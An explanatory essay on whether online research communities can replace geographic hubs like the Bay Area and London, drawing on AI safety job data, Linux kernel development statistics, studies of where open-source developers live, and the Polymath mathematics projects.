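# Distributed online research communities as substitutes for geographic clusters

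## What a research hub supplies and what would count as replacing it

A research hub, or cluster, is a place where many researchers in one field live and work near each other, as software developers do in Silicon Valley. Members of a distributed research community work from wherever they live and communicate mainly online, through forums, chat servers, shared code and video calls. Such communities have produced mathematical proofs, large AI models and widely used software.

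People who produce papers, programs and proofs still pay high rents to live near one another in hubs, even though sending their work online costs almost nothing and it arrives complete. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (Wachs, Schueller and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on clusters in industries as different as cars in Detroit and shoes in southern Italy, and cites a 2015 estimate that nine cities held 40% of all US software jobs. Even open-source developers, who give their code away online, cluster in a few regions. The usual explanation is that skilled people who live near one another meet, come up with ideas and attract more people with ideas, and that these gains make up for the rent.

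Nearness alone does not seem to be enough to make a cluster succeed. Wachs and colleagues conclude from the Italian shoe study that a cluster's success depends on its social networks and on how well its members understand each other. If ties between people account for most of a cluster's benefits, then ties formed in online communities might provide some of them too.

A hub can also outlast the reasons for it, because people move to where others already are. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, a post about shared offices for AI safety, describes how hard it is to start an office in a new city, where the local movement struggles to grow without one and an office makes little sense without people to use it. High rents in an established hub are therefore evidence that living there is worth a lot to each person, given that everyone else is there, but much weaker evidence that the field needed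 a hub in the first place.

### Alignment research and where it happens

AI alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and to find out when they do not. The work is broadly either conceptual or empirical. Conceptual work means reasoning about how AI systems could fail or how people could make them safe. Empirical work means experimenting on models by training them, testing them, and examining what happens inside them. Someone with a laptop and time can do much of the conceptual work, while experiments may need expensive computers or access to a company's models.

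The balance of AI safety research has shifted towards experiments. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a post, catalogues 323 events in the field's history up to June 2026. Foundations and strategy account for 67% of the events in 2005–2013 and 6% in 2024–2026. These are shares of one author's catalogue, and the amount of conceptual work may well have grown while its share fell.

The AI safety field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from roughly 300 in 2022, and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from roughly 100.

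Much of this work happens in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, but the share is uncertain because the public figures count job adverts or countries, not researchers by city. In an undated thread, *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a commenter counted 112 AI safety and policy roles on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. San Francisco had 61 of them (54%), London had 16 (14%), and 35 were elsewhere or remote. The more recent *AI Engineering* (2026), a job board's snapshot from April 2026, covers AI jobs of every sort. It places 48.2% of the adverts it could locate in the Bay Area and 5.6% in London, with about 12% remote. Adverts are an imperfect measure of where people work, because fast-growing organisations advertise more than settled ones and many people are hired without an advert.

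Counts by country look far more spread out. According to *AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), authors at US organisations appear on 21% of English-language AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, authors in China on 12% and authors in Germany on 5%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that the American share rises to 44% among the most-cited tenth of articles. These counts use a much broader definition of AI safety. The American total alone is 11,829 articles, more than a few hundred specialists could plausibly write. The community that calls its work alignment is probably much more geographically concentrated than this wider literature.

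Organisations' choices of location also suggest that physical presence in a hub matters. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared research centre, justified its location in its founding pitch partly by saying that London was the only city outside the Bay Area with offices of all the major AI labs. The British government's AI institute (UK AISI) opened a second office in San Francisco even though it could use video calls. Its *Announcing our San Francisco office* lists hiring, closer work with its American counterpart and contact with the wider research community as the reasons.

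### Seven functions of a hub

Accounts of why researchers move to a hub keep returning to the same few benefits. They make a usable checklist for any online community that might take its place:

- Matching people to projects and jobs. The author of *Location Discussion Takeaways*, an older post on whether a Bay Area community should move elsewhere, and a colleague had each worked at four different organisations there.
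- Passing on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to write down. A newcomer watches an experienced researcher abandon an experiment and learns which warning signs mattered.
- Chance contact. Oliver Habryka thinks it very unlikely that he would have started LessWrong 2.0, the relaunch of a forum where much alignment discussion takes place, had he not known another member socially.
- Apprenticeship. MATS, a fellowship that places newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, based its autumn 2026 cohort mainly in Berkeley and London.
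- Trust and reputation. A mentor who has watched someone work for ten weeks can vouch for them to an employer who has never met them.
- Motivation and steady attention. Close friends and partners nearby keep people stable enough to go on with slow work.
- Shared facilities and confidential access. A lab's employee can run experiments on a model that the lab has not released, and talk about the results with colleagues down the corridor.

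MATS's survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 gives some evidence of how much people value these things. Of the 123 who answered, 32 said the programme had helped them with research or technical skill, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Three of these four most common answers have to do with becoming known and trusted. Alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer such a survey, and the answers do not separate the value of having a mentor from the value of being in the same building as one.

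A hub supplies all seven functions together, so a person who moves there gets them all without having to know which ones they needed. Some are also available separately. For example, according to the listing *Safety Fellowship*, OpenAI's 2026 pilot fellowship for outside safety researchers let fellows work remotely or in Berkeley. An online community may therefore provide four functions well and three badly, and whether that is good enough depends on the work.

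### Tacit knowledge, weak ties, and core and periphery

Codified knowledge is knowledge that text, code or proofs can pass on in full. A trained reader with a correct and complete proof has everything needed to check it, wherever its author lives. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but cannot fully put into words. A cyclist, for example, keeps her balance without being able to state the rule she follows. In research, tacit knowledge includes a sense of which results look suspicious, which questions deserve a year of work, and whether a failing experiment has a bug or is based on a wrong idea. People mostly learn this by working beside someone who has it and who interrupts them when they go wrong.

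Some unwritten knowledge is not tacit in this strict sense. Weronika Zurek, a fellow working on recruitment and training for AI safety, tried to learn which skills the field lacked. In *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), she reports that the important insights were either "not written down at all" or in unpublished documents, and passed between people who ran into each other at conferences. Most of them could go into a blog post, but nobody had found the time, or perhaps nobody wanted to share them publicly. Zurek responded by getting the job board's data and publishing an analysis, which is the kind of work an online community does well. Online communities have more trouble sharing tacit knowledge like the cyclist's, although recordings of people at work and open logs of failed attempts can convey some of it.

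A weak tie is a link between acquaintances, people who know each other but spend little time together and are not close. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the idea famous in 1973. Weak ties are useful because close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, so they have little new to tell each other. An acquaintance is more likely to move in another circle and hear different news, including about jobs and half-formed projects. The internet makes weak ties very easy to keep up, since a person can follow hundreds of near-strangers in a few minutes a day.

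Whether it is as good at creating them is less clear. VoxEU's *Disrupting science*, a column by economists who study research teams, repeats Edward Glaeser's 1998 argument that digital tools only allow contact that at least one side has planned, unlike a chance meeting in a coffee queue. On this view, the chance encounters that matter a great deal for new ideas do not happen online. That looks too strong for today's forums, where a reader can stumble on a stranger's comment and reply, which is a chance encounter of a sort. But the stranger chose what to publish, and people will mention over coffee a doubt or a rough idea that they would never post.

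The last pair of terms concerns who does the work. In most online projects a few contributors, the core, do most of it, and a large periphery each do a little. A community with ten thousand members and a core of fifteen is, for many purposes, a group of fifteen. If those fifteen share an office, or became friends in one city before they went online, then the project is much less distributed than its membership list suggests. (Economic geographers use the same words for places. Wachs and colleagues note that the norms and practices of the software industry tend to flow from core locations to peripheral ones, so that even people far from a hub may be working in its style.)

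### Three meanings of "substitute"

An online community substitutes for a hub if it reduces the need for the hub, and complements it if each makes the other more useful. People who disagree about which of these is happening are often answering different questions.

One question is whether a distributed group can do a single task as well as a co-located group would have. Inspecting the proof or program shows how good the distributed group's result is, but how well a co-located group would have done is usually guesswork, because nobody gave the same problem to a comparable group in one building. Equal results also don't show where the idea came from, and members of teams spread across cities take less part in conceiving the research than members of teams in one place.

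A researcher deciding whether to move wants to know whether she would do as well from home, in learning, jobs and influence as well as finished papers. She also has to weigh the rent. A commenter on *Most EAs should probably not be living in high cost of…*, a post addressed to effective altruists (people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), offered a toy model of this choice. Frugality can save at most what a person now spends, while moving to the "boomtown" of their field, such as Berkeley or London for AI safety, might raise their earnings or impact tenfold. The cap on savings is arithmetic, but the tenfold gain is an assumption, and comparing people who moved with people who stayed would not confirm it, because the movers more often had a job offer, a visa and savings before they left.

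The most ambitious claim is that a whole field could do without its hub. This can be false even if distributed groups match co-located ones on many tasks and many individuals thrive where they already live. A researcher in Nairobi, for example, might do excellent work by building on posts that people in Berkeley wrote after arguing over lunch. She wouldn't need to move, but she would lose a great deal if those people left Berkeley and scattered.

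VoxEU's column reports that in the sciences after 2010, when a co-located team split up and a member moved to a highly ranked university, the whole team's work tended to benefit. It attributes this to the member picking up ideas from new colleagues nearby and using better software to share them with the rest of the team. It concludes that local and digital networks are "complements rather than substitutes". Other explanations are possible, since leading universities also recruit scientists whose work is about to become more successful. Still, the argument shows why a distributed team's success is poor evidence against hubs when each member works in one.

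### The selection problem

People write only about the online research projects that worked. Groups that lost interest after a month leave behind an inactive chat server and no written history. Suppose 200 groups try to do research online and four succeed. Someone who has read only about those four will think the method is reliable, even though its success rate is 2%.

The choice of problem also biases the evidence. Organisers who know they will work online look for problems that divide into pieces, that strangers can join without long training, and in which contributions can be checked without trusting the contributor. These features make success more likely, but many research problems lack them. Success on such a problem is therefore weak evidence about how well online communities would handle research where the hard part is defining the problem.

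Hubs benefit from the same distortion. Wachs and colleagues credit regional networks for Silicon Valley's recovery from serious setbacks in the 1980s. Silicon Valley became the standard example of a cluster, while the places that tried to copy it and failed are less famous. Stories of lucky meetings are also skewed, because people remember the acquaintance who led to a new forum and forget the hundreds who led to nothing. *Location Discussion Takeaways* tells the story of LessWrong 2.0. Its author suspects there are others like it but feels confident telling only that one.

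A famous case can show that something is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires either large samples that include obscure teams or a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Individual projects are still useful because their records often show who did the work, whether the core members already knew each other, who paid for the computers, and when someone decided it was time to meet in person.

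## Open-source software: who does the work and where they live

Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. People who had never met were building it together by email in the early 1990s, and they left a public record of nearly every change. Researchers can use that record to see who did the work and, less reliably, where they live.

The best-known project is the Linux kernel, the central program of an operating system that runs most web servers and every Android phone. Linus Torvalds released it in 1991 while he was a student in Helsinki, and he still decides what goes into the official version. The project has no office, and many of its contributors work for companies that compete with one another.

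### How a change gets into Linux

Thousands of people can work on the kernel at once because its code is modular, made of parts that developers can change more or less separately. Someone who repairs the driver for a light sensor (the code that lets the kernel use that device) doesn't need to know how the kernel stores files. Each part has one or more maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. Most pairs of contributors never have to agree on anything, so they don't need to meet.

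Suppose a developer in Porto notices that her laptop's light sensor gives wrong readings after the laptop wakes from sleep. She copies the kernel's code and history to her machine with Git, the version-tracking program Torvalds wrote in 2005 for kernel development. She corrects the faulty lines and produces a patch, a text listing the lines to remove and add, with a short explanation of what went wrong. She signs it to certify that she has the right to submit the code. Then she looks up who maintains the sensor's driver and emails the patch to them and to a public mailing list.

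Anyone on the list can reply. One reviewer asks whether the fix works on older laptops, the maintainer asks the author to split it in two, and she posts a second version and then a third. Repeated revision is normal, and the list's archive, LKML (2026), includes a set of 13 related patches by Eliav Farber that had reached its fifth version in August. Meanwhile, automated systems compile the kernel with the new code for many kinds of processor and email the author if something breaks.

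When the maintainer is satisfied, he adds his own sign-off and puts the patch in his tree, a copy of the kernel with the changes he has accepted. Another copy, linux-next, combines the maintainers' trees to reveal conflicts early. Brown (2026) told Torvalds in June, in *-next status as at v7.1*, that 11,633 commits (recorded changes) were waiting in linux-next, including 1,728 from the graphics tree and 1,608 from networking. An earlier note in the same series, *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, lists a file-system tree stuck at an old version because an automated build had failed, and several trees with missing sign-offs.

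After each release, Torvalds opens a merge window of about two weeks and pulls in the maintainers' trees. Corbet (2026), in *The first half of the 7.1 merge window*, counted 3,855 changes in the first four days of one such window. The patch from Porto arrives among them. Several weekly test versions follow, mostly for fixing bugs, and the finished version comes out nine or ten weeks after the previous release. Years later, someone who wonders why those lines look odd can find her name, the date and her explanation, and reverse the change if it was a mistake.

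This process does some of the jobs of a hub. A maintainer can judge a patch without knowing the developer. Newcomers can learn what good maintainers object to by reading thousands of archived reviews, which is a kind of apprenticeship, though limited to the objections that someone wrote down. Review is hard work, and many developers would rather write code than read other people's. In *netdev development stats for 7.1*, Kicinski (2026) tries to correct for this in the kernel's networking section by giving each participant a score, roughly the number of patches they reviewed minus the number they posted.

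The method works best when a contribution is small and others can check it. A proposal to redesign how the kernel manages memory is much harder to handle by email, because reviewers have to predict its consequences over years rather than inspect twenty lines. Reviewers also have little defence against a contributor who spends years earning their trust in order to abuse it, as someone did before planting a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool.

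### Who contributes and who pays them

The number of developers contributing to Linux kernel releases is still growing. Version 2.6.11, released in 2005, had 389 (Linux Magazine, *Kernel Statistics*). Version 6.19, released in February 2026, had 2,141, a record at the time (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for 6.19*). Later releases set new records in April, with 2,362 developers (Corbet, 2026, *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*), and in August, with 2,652, according to BayLibre, a company whose engineers contribute to the kernel. In October, 3,021 people contributed 18,765 commits to version 7.3 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*). Of those contributors, 807 (27%) were contributing for the first time, compared with 333 (16%) in February.

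AI tools may explain part of the jump, but nobody seems to know how much. About 5% of the commits in August's version carried a tag for AI assistance, according to a count cited by OMG! Ubuntu (2026). Torvalds wrote that month that many late fixes came from AI review, according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. He also blamed AI, mostly as a joke, for the size of an early test version of October's release. Constantin (2026) notes in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the tags could have shown whether AI was responsible.

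Most of these developers are paid for their work. LWN, the news site that publishes Corbet's statistics, found this by matching commits to employers in 2007, when people still commonly described Linux as the work of volunteers. More recent figures cover the maintainers who pass patches on to Torvalds. For version 6.15, in May 2025, LWN found that maintainers at Meta handled 12.5% of patches and those at Google 10.3%. Maintainers with no employer handled 2.4%, and those whose employer was unknown another 2.8%. Maintainers with a known employer, usually a company, therefore handled about 95% of patches. The share of employed people among all contributors is probably lower, because volunteers are less likely to have the time to be maintainers.

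An employer can supply much of what a hub supplies. A kernel developer at Intel has a steady income, expensive test machines and experienced colleagues to ask, whether or not they share an office. Linux therefore shows that employees of rival firms can build something very complicated together online, but it is weaker evidence of what unpaid strangers could do.

### How concentrated the work is

In a project with many contributors, a small core may do most of the work. Suppose ten people made 100 commits between them: 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 8, 20 and 60. A Lorenz curve orders them from least to most active and plots the share of the work done by the first person, the first two, and so on. Here the first five people did 6% of the work, the first eight did 20% and the first nine did 40%. If everyone had done the same amount, the plot would be a straight diagonal line.

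The Gini coefficient measures how far the curve sags below that diagonal. It is the area between the two lines divided by the area under the diagonal. With both axes running from 0 to 1, the area under the diagonal is 0.5 and the area under this curve is 0.146, so the Gini coefficient is (0.5 − 0.146) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.71. A value of 0 means equal shares, and values near 1 mean one person does almost all the work.

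A high Gini coefficient is not always a bad sign. If ten more people join the project and make one commit each, the coefficient rises to 0.73, although nobody is doing less. Commits are also a crude unit, since one might correct a spelling mistake and another might replace the scheduler.

For that reason engineers also use the truck factor, the number of people a truck would have to hit before the project stalled. A common way to estimate it is to work out from the project's history who knows each file well, then remove the most knowledgeable people one at a time until more than half the files have nobody left who knows them. Say the imaginary project has 40 files. Its busiest contributor is the only one who knows 18 of them, the next busiest is the only one who knows 6, only those two know another 4, and the other eight people know the remaining 12. Without the busiest contributor, nobody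 knows 18 of the files, which is less than half. Without the top two, nobody knows 28, so the truck factor is 2. The busiest contributor could raise it by teaching colleagues about her files, even if she still made 60% of the commits.

In *Two Case Studies of Open Source Software Development* (2002), Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb measured how work on the Apache web server was divided. Apache's leading developers had other jobs, lived far apart, talked through email lists and settled disagreements by voting. Nearly 400 people contributed code, but the 15 most active made 83% of the changes and wrote 88% of the new lines. The same 15 made only 66% of the changes that responded to bug reports, which came from about 3,000 people. Mockus and colleagues suggested that a core of 10 to 15 is about as large as informal coordination allows, and that bigger projects need stricter rules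 about who owns which code.

Linux seems to have grown by dividing into parts with their own maintainers. ADTmag's *Linux at 25* (2016) reports that the ten most prolific kernel developers had made only 7.5% of all changes since 2005. The long period explains part of the difference from Apache, since people come and go over eleven years and the top ten in any one year would have a larger share of that year's work. Even so, Linux looks more like a federation of small groups than one group with a very large fringe.

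*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that firms would have to spend $8.8 trillion if each had to write for itself all the open-source code it uses. It also gives the most extreme figure, that 5% of developers created 96% of this value. The method counts a package once for every firm that uses it, so a short program used in thousands of products counts for a great deal, as do its two or three authors. The 96% therefore measures how much others depend on these developers' work, and their share of the labour was far smaller.

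Apache's 15 core developers lived in different places, which is good evidence that a small group can write important software without sharing a building. The other 385 contributors add less to that evidence than one might expect from such a large group.

### When the core leaves

A project that depends on two or three people is in danger when they get tired, change jobs or have children. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues examined 1,932 popular projects for *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019) and found that 16% had at some point lost their entire "truck factor", the smallest group of developers whose departure would stall a project. Of those projects, 41% survived because new people took over.

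More than half of the projects that lost their core developers did not recover, even though the code, its history and the old discussions were still there for anyone to read. Presumably they lacked someone willing to spend their evenings on the work, and some of the unwritten knowledge of why the program was built as it was. But a stranger could step in only because everything was public. When the only two people who understand a private research project leave, an outsider usually can't find out what they were doing.

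Occasional contributors run a program on odd machines and for odd purposes, so they find faults that its developers would never see, as the thousands of people who reported bugs to Apache did. Future core developers also come from this group. Most of October's 807 newcomers to Linux will probably never send a second patch, but one of them may well be a maintainer in 2036. AI review tools could take over some of the bug-finding, which may leave newcomers with fewer easy ways to begin. It isn't clear where future maintainers would then get their practice.

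### Where the developers live

Geographers and economists have mapped developers with data from GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. Wachs and colleagues started from 1,124,874 accounts with at least 100 commits over 2019 and 2020. They located 587,852 of them, mostly from what people wrote on their profiles.

Open-source work has spread out across countries. The American share of active developers fell from 38.7% in 2010 to 24.6% in early 2021, while the shares of China, India, Brazil and Russia rose. The Bay Area had about 3.7% of the developers whose region was known, roughly half of an earlier estimate for 2010.

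Within countries, developers remain tightly clustered. Wachs and colleagues compared each region's share of a country's developers with its share of the population, added up the absolute differences, and divided by the largest total possible in that country. The score runs from 0, when developers are spread like the rest of the population, to 1, when they all live in the smallest region. For example, if the smaller of two regions has a fifth of the people and half of the developers, the differences add up to 0.6, the largest possible total is 1.6, and the score is about 0.38. European countries averaged 0.41 for open-source developers, 0.23 for high-tech workers and 0.09 for people with a university education. Only Greece did not follow this order. The comparison with other groups covers only Europe because Wachs and colleagues had no matching statistics elsewhere.

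Open-source developers are more geographically concentrated than high-tech workers in general. Wealth, education and internet access explain only about half of the differences between European regions, which suggests that historical accidents matter too. People and ideas also move towards established centres. Linus Torvalds began Linux in Finland and now lives in the Pacific Northwest. The programming language Ruby came from Japan, but much of its popularity came from Ruby on Rails, a toolkit from Chicago.

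*Bit by Bit* (Goldbeck, 2023) covers about 191,000 developers in the United States who worked on public projects with others between 2015 and 2021. It reports that 79.8% of them lived in ten of the country's 179 economic areas (cities with their surroundings), which held 32.2% of the population. That share may be too high. The paper also gives an average of 1,895 users per area, which would add up to about 339,000 people, far more than the sample. In addition, *Productivity Spillovers among Knowledge Workers in Agglomerations* (Abou El-Komboz and Fackler, 2023), which uses the same archive of GitHub data, reports that the top ten cities held roughly 50 to 55% of American and Canadian users in the technologies for which it gives figures. Including Canada lowers the share somewhat, but hardly by that much, though even the lower figures show strong clustering.

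Goldbeck then compared the number of links between developers within each area with the number between each pair of areas, allowing for how many developers lived in each. He counted two developers as linked if they had both contributed to the same project. Developers in the same area had about ten times as many links as would otherwise be expected. (He writes "nine times as much" in his summary, but his coefficient of 2.329 on a logarithmic scale implies a factor of about 10.3.) Beyond that, distance hardly mattered. Each additional 100 kilometres went with a drop of less than 1% in links, so a developer in Chicago was about as likely to work with someone in Seattle as with someone in Atlanta, after allowing for the number of developers in each place.

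The ninefold figure is an average over areas, most of which are small. The effect was 94% smaller in the ten largest areas than in the rest, and at the median, being in the same area was associated with 2.8 times as many links. The effect was about three times larger among inventors of computer-science patents than among software developers, and nearly four times larger among Facebook friends. Writing software seems to depend less on place than inventing or friendship does, as one would expect of work whose product is fully codified, although these groups differ in many other ways.

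Most open-source teams are located in a single area. In Goldbeck's data, two-thirds of projects with more than one contributor had all of them in the same area. A typical team had only two members, and members who did not state a location could have been anywhere. The true share is therefore probably lower, but the famous global projects are still unusual.

In *Defying Gravity* (2023), Fackler, Hofmann and Laurentsyeva applied a gravity model to contributions between 727 cities worldwide from 2012 to 2021. Economists developed the model to explain trade, which is greater between large countries and smaller between distant ones. The researchers estimated an elasticity of −0.493 with respect to distance, and they write that this means contributions fall by about 50% when distance doubles.

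That doesn't follow from an elasticity of −0.493, which means that contributions are proportional to distance raised to the power of −0.493. Doubling the distance multiplies contributions by 2 to the power of −0.493, or about 0.71, a fall of 29%. Halving them would take about four times the distance. Fackler and colleagues seem to have read the coefficient directly as a percentage, and to have done the same for pairs of cities with at least some contributions, where they report a fall of about 40% instead of 24%. This doesn't affect the estimated elasticities.

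Most of the fall happens over short distances, so a single figure for "doubling" is misleading. When the model uses distance bands instead, cities 50 to 100 kilometres apart exchange about 16% as many contributions as it predicts within one city, and cities more than 700 kilometres apart exchange about 2%. Fackler and colleagues describe the effect as roughly level beyond 300 kilometres. This is consistent with Goldbeck's conclusion that being in the same place matters far more than the distance between places. The elasticity shrank to about −0.3 in 2020, when lockdowns sent office teams home.

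Borders also reduce collaboration, but estimates of how much vary widely. *Virtually Borderless* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) found a 16.4% reduction among some 144,000 European developers, while the coefficient for foreign countries in the worldwide model implies a reduction of about 94%. The gap is too wide to treat either figure as a general law, though the European one is more believable for neighbouring countries with similar institutions. A shared language nearly doubled contributions in the worldwide model.

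### Whether nearness helps or jobs just cluster

These maps don't show that developers work better near one another. Developers live where software jobs are, and many of them write open-source code for their employer. In Abou El-Komboz and Fackler's data, 62% of commits fell on weekdays between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m. Two colleagues whose company runs an open-source project will appear as a co-located pair even if sitting together doesn't improve their work. Collaboration can also lead to co-location, since people who meet online sometimes get jobs in the same city through their public code.

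Goldbeck could check part of this, because about 30% of his users named an employer. Among them, people at the same organisation had 5.3 times more links within an area than across areas, and people at different organisations had 3.7 times more. Shared employers therefore explain only part of why links concentrate within areas. Meetups, friendships and ties between former colleagues might explain the rest.

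Inside the biggest technology firms, such as Google and Microsoft, the effect of being in the same area almost disappeared (0.13 times more). These employees use the same internet as everyone else, so better software alone can't be the reason. They also have common managers, shared goals, a way to find the right person to ask, and a reason to trust colleagues they have never met in other offices. A loose online community would have to build those things itself.

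The effect of sharing an area was 38% smaller among pairs with more experience on the platform, which fits the idea that novices need people nearby. But it was also 61% smaller for pairs with a large gap in experience. Newcomers seem to find peers locally and experts far away, perhaps because most places have few experts. These distant links may be weak, however. Goldbeck found that collaboration at a distance was more sporadic, often only one or two commits, and newcomers who contribute to the same large project as an expert do not necessarily get mentoring.

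The best evidence that proximity itself helps comes from developers whose surroundings changed. Abou El-Komboz, Fackler and Goldbeck (2024), in *Productivity Spillovers among Knowledge Workers in Agglomerations*, found that a developer made 2.8% more commits when the local cluster in their technology grew by 10%. They measured cluster size as the city's share of all developers using a given group of programming languages. An earlier version by Abou El-Komboz and Fackler, with the same estimate, followed 21,116 developers who were active in every period from 2015 to 2021, including 4,598 who moved. It compared each developer with themselves at other times, so the result can't be explained by naturally prolific developers happening to live in San Francisco.

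Someone may still move to San Francisco because she has taken a job that involves more open-source work, and the resulting rise in her output would then be wrongly attributed to the people around her. To deal with this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, a source of change in the cluster that should be unrelated to her own circumstances. If a project that other people in San Francisco work on suddenly attracts contributors in New York, it will probably attract more in San Francisco too, and so enlarge the cluster around her. She doesn't work on that project, so any gain in her output should come from having more people nearby. The 2024 version concludes that the effect is causal.

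The design is clever but has weak points. A project may grow because its whole field is growing, which could make a developer busier wherever she lived, and the controls for trends in each programming language only partly rule this out. The data also contain only public commits, so someone who switches from private to public work looks more productive without being so. Abou El-Komboz and Fackler found a statistically weaker result when they included less active users. The estimate also can't be extrapolated very far. The Bay Area had 236 times as many users of JavaScript and related languages as the median city, and applying the 2.8% rule to that gap implies that a developer who moved there would make more than four times as many commits.

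The gains were larger in co-located teams and in leisure projects. Because no employer sets the pace in leisure projects, this suggests that jobs don't explain everything. Working near other developers probably makes people somewhat more productive, even in a field with excellent online tools, though clustered jobs and colleagues still account for much of the pattern on the maps. We can't tell from these studies how much open-source software would exist if its clusters had never formed.

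### Meeting in person

Distributed projects still meet in person. About 30 Linux maintainers gather each year at an invitation-only summit, mainly to discuss how the project runs. Several hundred developers attend the Linux Plumbers Conference, where they work on designs that involve several parts of the system. Debian, an operating system that volunteers assemble from Linux and other open-source programs, has held a yearly conference since 2000. Python's core developers spend a week together each year writing code.

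Companies with remote staff have done the same. According to an insider's account on longform.social, GitHub let employees work wherever they liked but brought them all together for a week every year. It also sent small teams to live in one house for a week when they had to finish something difficult. Unlike a company, a volunteer project needs sponsors to pay for such gatherings.

Nobody seems to have measured what these meetings add. Developers who attend often say that a dispute that has dragged on for months by email can be settled in an afternoon, and that a blunt review is easier to take from someone they have had dinner with. If that is right, a few days together each year may build a good part of the trust that people in a hub develop over months, for a small fraction of what they pay in rent. But the benefits go to those who can attend. A maintainer at Google can charge the trip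 to her employer, while a volunteer in Lagos may have to pay the fare, take a week off work and get a visa.

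## The Polymath projects: mathematics in blog comments

On 27 January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. Large groups had already worked on mathematical jobs that divide easily, such as searching for big prime numbers on thousands of home computers. Gowers was asking about problems that don't naturally split into many small tasks, which mathematicians usually attack alone or with one or two colleagues. He proposed letting anyone with something to say about such a problem say it in public.

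Gowers expected two advantages. If many people think about a problem, one of them is more likely to get lucky. They also know different things, so one person may spend weeks on a claim that somebody else already knows is false. Michael Nielsen, a physicist whose talk on doing science online had prompted the post, wrote in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* that finding the right person to ask is often as much work as solving the problem yourself. In a hub, a mathematician might run into that person at lunch. Gowers hoped that a comment thread could also connect them.

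### Noughts and crosses in many dimensions

Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem for his experiment, which one can picture as a fact about noughts and crosses. Each square of the board is labelled with two numbers from 1 to 3, with 11 in one corner and 33 in the opposite one. In a line, one or both numbers run from 1 to 3 together, and any other number stays fixed. Fixing the first number at 2 gives the row 21, 22, 23, and letting both run gives the diagonal 11, 22, 33. The other diagonal doesn't count, because one number rises while the other falls.

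A player who marks as many squares as possible without completing a line can mark 6 of the 9 squares on the flat board (67%) and 18 of the 27 cells on a 3 × 3 × 3 cube (67%). On a four-dimensional board, where each cell's label has four numbers, she can mark 52 of 81 cells (64%), and in six dimensions 450 of 729 (62%). The theorem implies that this share falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. For any side length and any fraction above zero, there is some number of dimensions beyond which every set containing that fraction of the cells includes a complete line. Gowers compared the problem to playing noughts and crosses alone and trying to lose, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010).

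Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the only proof used advanced methods from another field, ergodic theory. Gowers wanted a proof that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements. He suggested an approach for boards with three cells to a side, and said that a convincing explanation of why the approach couldn't work would also count as a result.

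### Six weeks on two blogs

Gowers asked for short comments that others could build on, and he welcomed half-formed and even wrong ideas. He asked people who thought they could answer a question by going away to work on it for two weeks to explain their idea instead. The project's rules, quoted in *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013), described an ideal comment as a "quantum of progress". Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion.

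Work began on 1 February. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA 2009), the first commenters included József Solymosi of the University of British Columbia, Arizona schoolteacher Jason Dyer, and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. After a week, Nielsen counted nearly 300 substantive comments from about 14 people.

A blog shows comments in the order they arrive, which makes several simultaneous lines of argument hard to follow. According to Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we're free to make up conventions*, a sociological study of the project's records, participants coped by numbering their comments and dividing the work into threads on Gowers's and Tao's blogs. Each new thread started at a different multiple of 100 so that no two comments shared a number. Nielsen set up a wiki for background material. On Tao's blog, people worked on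 exact counts for small boards, including the figures given above for four and six dimensions. In late February Gowers wrote "Got it! Details below in an hour's time (after my lecture)" and told readers to expect comment 812.

On 10 March he announced that the problem was probably solved. The group had found a proof of the full theorem, for boards of any side length, by a different route from the one he had suggested. Writing it up took several months, and the paper appeared in 2012 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

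Published counts of participants differ because they measure different things. In *The Polymath project* (2009), Nielsen counted 23 people who, after seven weeks, had made mathematical contributions notable enough to appear on the wiki's timeline. Gowers and Nielsen later reported in *Nature* that 27 people had written about 800 substantive comments in 37 days, in a passage that Open Access News reprinted in *More on the Polymath project* (2009). Justin Cranshaw and Aniket Kittur, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, ranked 1,228 comments by importance and counted 39 people who had written them. Scientific American reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work.

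Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but he wrote that the number settled down to "a handful, all of whom I knew personally". Polymath1, as the project became known, therefore shows that a small group of acquaintances can solve a hard problem in public without meeting, but it is much weaker evidence that strangers can.

### Polymath8 and the gap between primes

Four years later, a problem about prime numbers attracted a larger group. One of the oldest questions about numbers is whether there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the area for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. Nobody had previously proved this for any fixed distance.

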